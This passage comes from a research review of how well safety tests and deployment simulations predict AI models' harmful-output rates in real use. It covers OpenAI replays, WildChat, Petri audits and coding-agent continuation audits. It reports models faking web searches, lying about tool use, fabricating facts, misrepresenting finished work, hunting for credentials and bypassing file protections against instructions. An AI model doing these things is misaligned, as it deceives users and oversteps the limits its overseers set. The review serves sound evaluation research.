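Lu and colleagues argue that unsafe replies are different because adversarial or unnatural questions elicit them more often. They compared PQR with four other methods, using either GPT-5-mini or Gemma 3 27B to write the questions. Three models rated how human the questions sounded on a scale from 1 to 5.

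| Method | Realism, GPT-5-mini | Unsafe replies, GPT-5-mini | Realism, Gemma 3 27B | Unsafe replies, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 1.74 | 22.8% | 2.49 | 4.2% |
| PQR | 4.36 | 18.2% | 3.92 | 9.3% |
| TAP | 2.28 | 8.1% | 3.41 | 5.6% |
| GEPA | 1.87 | 7.1% | 2.95 | 6.7% |
| ACE | 2.73 | 2.3% | 3.81 | 10.9% |
| Real shoppers' questions | 4.61 | Not measured | 4.61 | Not measured |

The results don't establish a general conflict between realism and finding unsafe behaviour. With GPT-5-mini, the least realistic method, PAIR, produced the most unsafe replies, which supports the argument for such a conflict, but PQR came second with by far the most realistic questions. With Gemma, the two most realistic methods produced the most unsafe replies and the least realistic method produced the fewest. The methods also differ in much more than realism, and five methods are too few to isolate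 its effect.

The realism ratings matched human ratings fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but they measure only whether a question sounds like a shopper's. A question can sound natural even if almost nobody asks it. PQR also keeps the questions that cause failures and builds on them, so the 18.2% comes from questions that are far from a random sample of what shoppers might say. To estimate how often the assistant gives unsafe replies in a real shop, Lu and colleagues would have had to run the real shoppers' questions through the same safety test.

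## Whether safety scores predict harmful-output rates in use

A test set that doesn't resemble real traffic can still predict which of two models will produce more harmful replies in use. Testing this requires comparing scores from before a release with failure rates measured afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models and also tested forecasts from deployment simulation. Scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of 13 large changes in failure rates, while simulation correctly predicted 12. Across all categories, however, simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change.

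### Replaying real conversations

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All used the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer, and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes Temporary Chats, employees' conversations and Codex, as well as the business, API and file-attachment conversations mentioned earlier, so its results may not hold for a company's own chatbot or for questions about an uploaded contract.

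To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers drew random user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2. They gave GPT-5.4 each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the conversation prefix) and had it write the next reply. For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 for a packing list, received one, and then asked, "What about for a toddler?", GPT-5.4 would get both questions and GPT-5.2's list, but answer only the second question.

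The new replies then go through the automated audit that found calculator hacking in the GPT-5.1 replay. Next, the researchers finalize a grader's instructions for each of 20 failure categories. The share of replies that the grader marks becomes the forecast, so 20 marked replies out of 200,000 give a forecast of 10 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users.

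Using one grader for both steps makes the comparison fair, but it also means the study tests how well simulation predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

Each simulation covers a single reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

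Three of the researchers introduced the approach in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The June 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of that paper's categories of misaligned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the earlier research could predict whether real rates would rise very significantly, even though the replay didn't fully reproduce real conditions. The June study is a harder test because it compares a numerical forecast for every category with the real rate and with two simpler forecasts.

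### Two simpler forecasts

The first of these uses Challenging Prompts. If a new model fails on more of them than the old model, the forecast is that failures will also become more common in use. This forecast exists for only nine categories of disallowed content. OpenAI uses these tests in its system cards and launch decisions, so their predictive value matters. OpenAI doesn't claim that the tests' error rates match those in real traffic, but a biased test can still rank models correctly if the bias is similar for each model.

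The other forecast is that the new model's failure rate in real use will equal the old model's. This forecast requires no testing, so a method that is no more accurate adds little to what a developer already knows from its logs.

### Which way failure rates moved

Nine categories and three releases give 27 comparisons. The last two rows are counted from the study's published results.

| Comparisons | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
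|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5× | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| All except extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Simulation was clearly better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes, which matter most to a developer. In five of the 13 cases, simulation was right and Challenging Prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Many of the smaller changes are probably noise. For example, the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm went from 5.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 5.5 with GPT-5.1. That is about 11 conversations in each sample, so no method could be expected to predict the direction of the change.

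Three of the five cases concern extremism, where Challenging Prompts gave every model the same score. Without that category, the two methods did almost equally well overall.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the only ones the researchers made without knowing the outcome. Both methods predicted the direction of change correctly in seven of those nine forecasts, but simulation was right about all four large changes and Challenging Prompts about two. The 12 out of 13 that OpenAI reports as 92% therefore comes mostly from releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect.

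### Tests that no longer register failures

GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all failed on 0% of the Challenging Prompts about extremism. Their harmful-output rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000, respectively. Because the test showed no difference between any two models, the study counted each comparison as a tie and therefore a miss.

A model's failure rate can change a lot without affecting a perfect score on a small test. Later models scored 92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1% on the extremism prompts, which fits a set of 53 prompts with four, two and one failures. A model that passes all 53 could still fail up to 5.5% of the time on prompts of this kind (with 95% confidence). Its failure rate could rise several times over, and it might well still pass every prompt. GPT-5.5 scored the 92.5%, so the test can still detect a large enough deterioration.

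Simulation's three correct forecasts out of three on extremism are also weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the rates are based on very few conversations. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 corresponds to less than one conversation in its sample, GPT-5.1's to about four and GPT-5.2's to about two. Simulation could easily have predicted the fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 by luck. The rise in GPT-5.4 is much better supported, since it is based on about 32 conversations.

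Two of the other three misses, none of which were ties, involved violent wrongdoing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, test failures again rose while the real rate fell, but both changes were smaller. The third miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which simulation also predicted incorrectly.

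### Sexual content in GPT-5.2

| Disallowed sexual replies | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 6.6% | 3.9% | −41% |
| Simulation, per 100,000 turns | 56.2 | 37.8 | −33% |
| Real use, per 100,000 turns | 53.0 | 88.7 | +67% |

GPT-5.2 would have produced about 31 disallowed sexual replies per 100,000 turns if the real rate had fallen in proportion to the test score, but it produced nearly three times as many.

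The simulation most likely underestimated GPT-5.2's failure rate because it had the model answer conversations from GPT-5.1's users. The starting figure in the study's next comparison, which appears to come from GPT-5.2 answering its own users' conversations, is 100.3, close to the real rate. The same model failed more than twice as often in that run, and unless the replay software also changed, the different conversations are the reason.

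Users may have asked for more sexual content after the release. The new model's earlier replies may also have led to more failures. For example, a user might give up if GPT-5.1 declined to write the first scene of an erotic story, but ask for five more scenes if GPT-5.2 wrote it. A replay of GPT-5.1's conversations would not include those later requests.

The test scores themselves were unstable. The GPT-5.5 system card, published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, lists failure rates on the sexual-content prompts of 6.7% for GPT-5.1 and 6.0% for GPT-5.2, so most of the improvement had disappeared. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, so the models may have changed as well as the measurement.

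In the scores Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, and the rates in real use rose by 2.2× and 1.7×, respectively. In the later card's revised scores, GPT-5.4 does better on both. With the revised scores, Challenging Prompts would have missed all four large changes between the two models.

### From a test score to a failure rate

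Direction alone doesn't say how often a model will fail. To turn a test score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

The line is fitted to the logarithms of the rates, so it describes ratios. If α is 1, halving the test failure rate halves the real rate, and if α is 0, the real rate stays the same whatever the test rate is. The researchers fitted each line to only three points, one each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because zero has no logarithm, they first adjusted each rate to (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of prompts or replies.

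For sexual content, the three test failure rates were 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9%, and the real rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The model with the highest test failure rate had the lowest real rate, and α is about −0.96. When GPT-5.4 then failed on 6.7% of the prompts, the formula gave a low forecast of 53.9, but the real rate was 110.2. Refitting the line for violent wrongdoing also gives a negative α. Three points are too few to show that better scores generally go with worse behaviour, but they don't support using these scores to forecast rates.

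The next table compares the three forecasts for GPT-5.4 in these nine categories and in three kinds of dishonesty that Challenging Prompts didn't cover.

| Failures per 100,000 turns | Real rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
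| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | No forecast | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | No forecast | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | No forecast | 11.0 |

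The study measures accuracy by multiplicative error, the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5×. The forecasts from Challenging Prompts were about 16× too low for non-violent wrongdoing and dozens of times too low for extremism. GPT-5.4 had failed on none of the test prompts in either category. The three earlier models had no failures for extremism either, so the data contained no real slope to fit.

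Simulation worked best for predicting how often the model lied about tools. Its forecast was within 5% of the real rate, while a developer who assumed no change would have missed a threefold rise.

Across all 20 categories, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5× both for simulation and for assuming no change. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates, pooled over three releases. This figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the categories differ so much in frequency. A forecast can achieve a high correlation mostly by reflecting that fabricated facts are common and unsafe replies about self-harm are rare.

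### Calculator hacking and imperfect replay

The largest error was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They were three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, so someone who relied on it would have thought the problem nearly solved.

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live product or because conversations change after release. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. Any gap between that result and the real rate comes from the replay, while any difference between that result and GPT-5.4's result on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations.

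If the replay had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so flaws in the replay must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed the problem.

OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right for these errors, but the sexual-content case suggests that changes in users' conversations can also cause a large error. The four models came out within about seven months of each other, in much the same product. A new tool or a sudden change in what people use ChatGPT for could make old conversations a much worse guide.

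Weekly swings in real rates also make forecasting harder. In the typical category, they were larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the swings. Williams and colleagues suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks, which they did not do in the main study.

### Registered forecasts and later corrections

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026. They say this was before the release, although OpenAI dated the system card March 5, a difference that may only be due to time zones. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

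They then found two mistakes that had favoured simulation. One was an error in calculating the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was.

| Forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
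| April 20, before anyone saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, after the outcomes were known | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Here p is the chance of a result at least this favourable to simulation if it had no real advantage. The original March forecasts didn't significantly beat either alternative. The final p of 0.047 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

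These tests use a different measure of accuracy from multiplicative error:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

In this formula, p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures among N real replies. A lower score is better. Errors in forecasting common failures affect the score most, so a few categories determine the result. Simulation scored worse than "no change" overall. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts added more to its score than the entire gap between the two methods, but the gap would have been far larger without its good forecast for lying about tools.

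Subtracting one published comparison from the other shows that predicting no change from the old rates also scored better than Challenging Prompts on the nine categories they share. A developer who adjusted the old rates using the new test scores would therefore have made the forecast worse.

Williams and colleagues argue that simulation is most useful when rates change a lot. Simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate moved by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, those 11 are by definition the categories where "no change" was wrong by at least 1.5×, and a developer can't know in advance which they will be. Still, a developer might reasonably accept slightly worse forecasts for stable categories to get warning of a large change, such as a tripling in lies about tools.

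The study's third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns. An audit of its real conversations found none. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

OpenAI built the models, owns the conversations, chose the categories and ran the grader. The researchers registered their forecasts and published the corrections, which makes selective reporting harder, and they reported results unfavorable to their own method. But outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private conversations.

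### Forecasts in later system cards

GPT-5.4 was the first model for which OpenAI tried simulation before release, mainly to check for serious deterioration. In the system card, OpenAI concluded that very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. After the release, lying about tools tripled, and replies that encouraged emotional reliance more than doubled.

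For GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The simulation showed a rise in fabricated facts, which OpenAI thought might come from false positives caused by the software that removes personal details. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz found this explanation possible but wrote, "I'll believe it when it happens".

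OpenAI never fairly checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real rates, because by the time it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered the comparison infeasible. It did have GPT-5.5 respond again to conversations that users had already had with that model. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure the quality of the replay, but not how well it forecasts a new model's behaviour in future conversations.

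For GPT-5.6 Sol, the test prompts and the simulation gave different results. It failed on 5.2% of the sexual-content prompts, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 5.6%, but the simulation predicted that sexual-content failures in use would rise 40%, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 turns. On the gore test, the failure rate rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, but the simulation showed no significant change. Some of the changes OpenAI called significant may be due to chance, because it used a 10% threshold for each of about 20 categories without correcting for the number of categories, so as many as two could pass by chance.

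### Forecasts for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may read files, run programs and contact other systems. The files may have changed since the original session. If developers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could do real damage during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. They asked a judge model to pick the real session from a pair. Without these resources, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The sessions came from OpenAI's staff.

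By September 2026, OpenAI was using this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. It reports that a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. Astra also did better in deliberately difficult workplace tests. Under the default instructions, 3.0% of its runs had a misaligned outcome, compared with 8.0% of Sol's.

Astra therefore does better than Sol by a factor of two or three on both methods, even though the absolute rates are about 50 times higher in the workplace tests. A difficult test can apparently show roughly how two models compare while greatly overstating how often either will fail. But the two methods cover different tasks and kinds of misbehaviour, so the similar ratios may be partly a coincidence. In the replay, Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although it did better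 overall.

Difficult prompts may not be the only reason agents fail more in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. In each situation, an agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved correctly less often in the tests.

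This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better whenever they noticed a test. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent might mistake a test of whether it respects a locked folder for a test of how resourcefully it can complete a task.

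OpenAI has begun to track this gap. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and deployment simulation as one way to understand behaviour during training and deployment.

### What this means for public benchmarks

Challenging Prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations, so the study doesn't show how well public benchmarks such as HarmBench or AIR-Bench predict failure rates in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 7 out of 13 result as applying to "standard tests", but the researchers compared simulation with only one kind of test from one company.

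Public benchmarks could be worse predictors because their prompts are usually further from what people send, but they could be better in some categories because they have more prompts. A model that passes all 1,000 independent prompts on one hazard, the number in AILuminate's official set, has a failure rate of at most about 0.3% on prompts of that kind. With 53 prompts, the limit is 5.5%.

How much the models differ probably matters too. OpenAI's four models were successive versions, and most of their failure rates changed by less than a factor of three from one release to the next. A benchmark that can't rank such similar models might still identify a model with hardly any safety training. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna produced flagged replies 15 times as often as Llama 2, which suggests how large the gap between models can be.

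Researchers could use that dataset for a rough check, because it has replies from 25 models that served visitors to the same website in the same months. They could run a benchmark on the models that are still available and compare the scores with each model's rate of flagged replies. Small differences would mean little, because visitors sometimes chose which model to talk to and the classifier that flagged the replies misses a lot. But if one model failed ten times as often as another on the benchmark and its replies weren't flagged more often, that would be a good reason to doubt that the benchmark predicts harm in use.

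## How well old public conversations stand in for current traffic

Deployment simulation works best with recent private conversations, which only the developer has. Outside researchers can replay old public ones instead, and OpenAI has checked how much accuracy is lost by doing so. The public conversations usually gave failure rates of roughly the right size for ChatGPT, but they were unreliable for measuring small differences between models. The check didn't cover coding agents or other companies' users.

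### Replaying WildChat with newer models

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat-1M, which ends in May 2024. They removed the final reply from each conversation and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write new ones. A GPT-5 grader then checked the new replies for 19 kinds of failure. The researchers compared the results with each model's real failure rates in ChatGPT, which they estimated from about 200,000 or more conversations per model.

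About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate, so a true rate of 20 per 100,000 turns could be estimated at anywhere from about 2 to 220. The correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65, but as with the private forecasts, part of that correlation reflects the wide range of the rates, which span four orders of magnitude.

Some of the error is also due to chance. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so a sample of 100,000 should contain about four, but could easily contain one or eight.

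The replay picked up failures that the original conversations couldn't have contained. GPT-5.1 faked web searches about as often on WildChat as in real use, although the WildChat conversations are at least 18 months older than the model.

Anyone choosing between models needs to know whether WildChat ranks them correctly on a given kind of failure. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57. With five models, a ranking that swaps the best and third-best but is otherwise correct has a correlation of 0.6 and puts seven of the ten possible pairs in the right order.

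### Why OpenAI's two texts give different figures

Williams and colleagues report a smaller version of the same experiment, and their figures look better at first sight.

| | Sheahan and Carroll | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Categories | 19 | 20 |
| Error with WildChat | 95% of estimates within 11× | 2.44× on average |
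| Private data for comparison | WildChat errors 1.86 times as large | 1.75× on average |
| Comparing models | Average rank correlation 0.57 | Right about 63.9% of pairs |
| Average error for misalignment | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| The same, with reasoning hidden from the grader | 4.0× | 3.1× |

The 11× and the 2.44× don't conflict, because the 11× is a limit that nearly all estimates fall within and the 2.44× is an average. Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with private data replayed from each model's own conversations, while the 1.75× comes from forecasts that mostly used the previous model's conversations, which makes prediction harder. Their categories differ slightly too, since they include biological risk but leave out sexual content involving minors and statements about being tested.

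They attribute the remaining differences to the two extra models. If so, misalignment errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged around 5× to raise the overall figure from 2.5× to 3.6×. These two are the oldest of the five models and the closest in time to WildChat, so the age of the conversations can't be the main reason for their errors.

An average error of 2.44× is also larger than the error from simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. That guess would have been off by roughly 2× on average, judging by the rates OpenAI later published. Outsiders couldn't have made it at the time because they didn't have GPT-5.2's rates. For a company that publishes no rates, replaying WildChat may still be the best way to estimate them.

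### Agentic failures

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their categories most relevant to agentic use: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors were about 37 times larger for these than for the other 13.

That figure can't be a ratio of multiplicative errors as OpenAI usually defines them. The smallest possible error is 1×, so the six categories would need an average error of at least 37×. But the average for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was 3.6×. The figure may be a mistake for 37%, or a comparison of absolute errors, which tend to be larger for common failures.

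WildChat estimates for the six categories also scored significantly worse on a statistical measure like the one OpenAI used for its registered forecasts. This measure gives more weight to common failures. If an estimate is half the true rate, the penalty is about 25 times as large for a failure that occurs 250 times per 100,000 turns as for one that occurs 10 times. WildChat is probably a weaker guide to these six categories, but it's unclear by how much.

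Even a moderate weakness here would matter, because the six categories account for about three-quarters of the failures OpenAI counted in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

WildChat gives a model few chances to fail in these ways. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one or two messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, which leaves the model no work to misrepresent. Agentic use has grown since 2024, so the gap between WildChat and current traffic has probably widened.

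Choosing final replies makes the replayed conversations even shorter. In about 59% of the replays, there are no messages before the user's prompt, compared with 39% of WildChat turns overall. Researchers could reduce this bias by sampling turns rather than conversations, as OpenAI does in its private simulations.

The real rates in the study come from ChatGPT rather than Codex, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence about coding agents. In a WildChat conversation about a database, the model has no access to an actual database that it could delete.

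### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outside researchers can usually read a model's replies but not its full chain of thought. To simulate this, Sheahan and Carroll showed the grader only the tool calls and the final reply. The average error for misalignment rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. In Williams and colleagues' version, it rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, which could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

The loss was much greater for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident answer can look the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

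A grader can also get the rate right while marking the wrong replies. Suppose a model gives the wrong opening hours for a museum. Without seeing the model's reasoning, a grader can't tell whether this was a fabrication or an honest mistake, so it might mark some honest mistakes as fabrications and miss about as many real fabrications. The total would be about right, but a developer trying to fix the problem would be reading the wrong conversations.

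OpenAI's check also applies only to OpenAI's graders. An outsider with different grading instructions could get very different rates from the same replies, as happened with the five benchmark scoring methods described earlier. The real rates would then not show how far off the outsider's estimates were.

### A ranking of models from four companies

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts each. They used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, because companies have different rules about what a model may write.

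Sheahan and Carroll then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. The Petri scores come from a chart in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Leike (2026), who calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric so far. Eleven models appear in both rankings, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

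Such close agreement is surprising because the tests have so little in common. Leike's examples of audit scenarios include a shopping assistant on the dark web and an AI that faces shutdown unless it harms people. WildChat conversations are mostly requests for stories, facts and code.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri rankings. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case the WildChat ranking is evidence about both. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. The two rankings would then agree because both mostly measure general quality, and neither would provide much evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for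 high-stakes behaviour alone would help to settle it.

Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. If newer models beat older ones on both tests, the rankings will match well even when neither test can tell apart two models released in the same month.

Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour replies that follow OpenAI's own policies. Sheahan and Carroll call this "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the bias. The match with Anthropic's ranking is better evidence against a strong bias, because Anthropic has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's models.

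None of this shows how often the other companies' models fail in real use. Sheahan and Carroll had no real-world failure rates for those models. They also accessed all the models through APIs, and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was much less safe through the API than on Anthropic's consumer site.

### Other companies' users

Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's, because its users were talking to ChatGPT's models. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Bing Copilot is the most direct evidence on another company's users, and it gives little reason to think WildChat represents them well.

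| Share of conversations | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, late summer 2024 | 55.3% | 11.6% |
| Looking up simple facts, late summer 2024 | 16.6% | 49.2% |
| Creative writing, users active on at most 10 days | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming, users active on at most 10 days | 14.5% | 5.1% |

The text and fact-checking figures come from almost the same weeks, so the age of the data can't explain those gaps. A model that invents facts mainly when people look things up would seem safer on WildChat than it would be for Copilot's users, while one that writes forbidden erotica would probably seem worse.

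Suh and Chang's results suggest that many of the differences between WildChat and another service's traffic would remain even if an evaluator knew that service's mix of tasks and reweighted WildChat to match it.

### Newer datasets that developers could check

Any developer could repeat OpenAI's check with another public dataset and publish only the failure rates, so its users' conversations would stay private.

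WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but being newer may not make it a better stand-in for current traffic. User messages in the public copy average about 2,000 tokens, according to Yan and colleagues, compared with 296 in WildChat-1M. Automated templates probably account for much of the increase. A developer would need to limit the repeated prompts and use the unfiltered version.

ShareChat would be more useful to companies other than OpenAI. Its conversations are longer, averaging 4.6 turns, and its users ask different products for different things. About 63% of messages to Perplexity seek information, compared with 34% of those to ChatGPT. But it has only 946 conversations with Claude, so a failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 replies would turn up about once.

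Suh and Chang's method could provide a first check that takes less work. A company could train a classifier to tell its private conversations from public ones and publish only the classifier's accuracy. In their experiments, models trained to imitate the users in one dataset did worse on another when the two datasets were easy to tell apart. It is still unknown whether failure rates also transfer less well between such datasets.

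For agent traffic, SWE-chat looks like the most promising stand-in. Baumann and colleagues link its sessions to saved versions of public code, so a tester could restore many of the files an agent was working on. Richards and colleagues' AgentLogs is much larger, but almost all of it covers a single agent. OpenAI could replay SWE-chat sessions with Codex and compare the results with Codex's real failure rates.

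Outsiders are already using SWE-chat without such a check. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real sessions at a natural point and continued them with three recent coding models acting as the agent. A DeepSeek model played the user, simulated the tools, and steered each session towards one of three situations, such as a task that required editing a locked file.

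The continuations seemed about as realistic as the sessions they came from. When a judge compared them with other real sessions, it rated the continuations more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios a model invented from scratch. That test used only ten of the 100 sessions.

The audits also showed that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept bypassing file protections after written project instructions prohibited it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped.

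But Lim and Neo arranged the temptations, so their results aren't estimates of how often agents overstep in real use. Agents overstepped in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the situation and the model. To turn such a figure into a real failure rate, an evaluator would also need to know how often a coding agent loses access to a project and finds a colleague's login details in a nearby file.

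## Rare and severe harms in samples of real traffic

Replaying real conversations, even perfectly, would reveal little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Some of these failures, such as giving usable help with a weapon, could be the most serious, so developers have good reason to keep testing models on prompts that hardly any user would send. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming doesn't show how likely the failures it finds are.

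### The chance of missing a rare failure

As mentioned earlier, a random sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, an example that Williams and colleagues also use. If failures are independent, the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

so the sample has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need about 30 million conversations.

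A failure this rare can still happen often on a large service. People sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's personal plans in June 2025, so a failure in one of every 10 million messages would have occurred about 260 times a day.

### What a clean result rules out

A similar calculation shows how high the failure rate could be after a test with no failures. If the rate is p and the tester runs n independent trials, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

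n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, which makes 3/n an upper limit with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

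Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 prompts, mentioned earlier, comes from the same calculation. It is a fairly weak guarantee, because a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The table extends the calculation to larger samples. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | In 2,100 | In 100,000 | In 1 million |
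|---|---|---|---|---|
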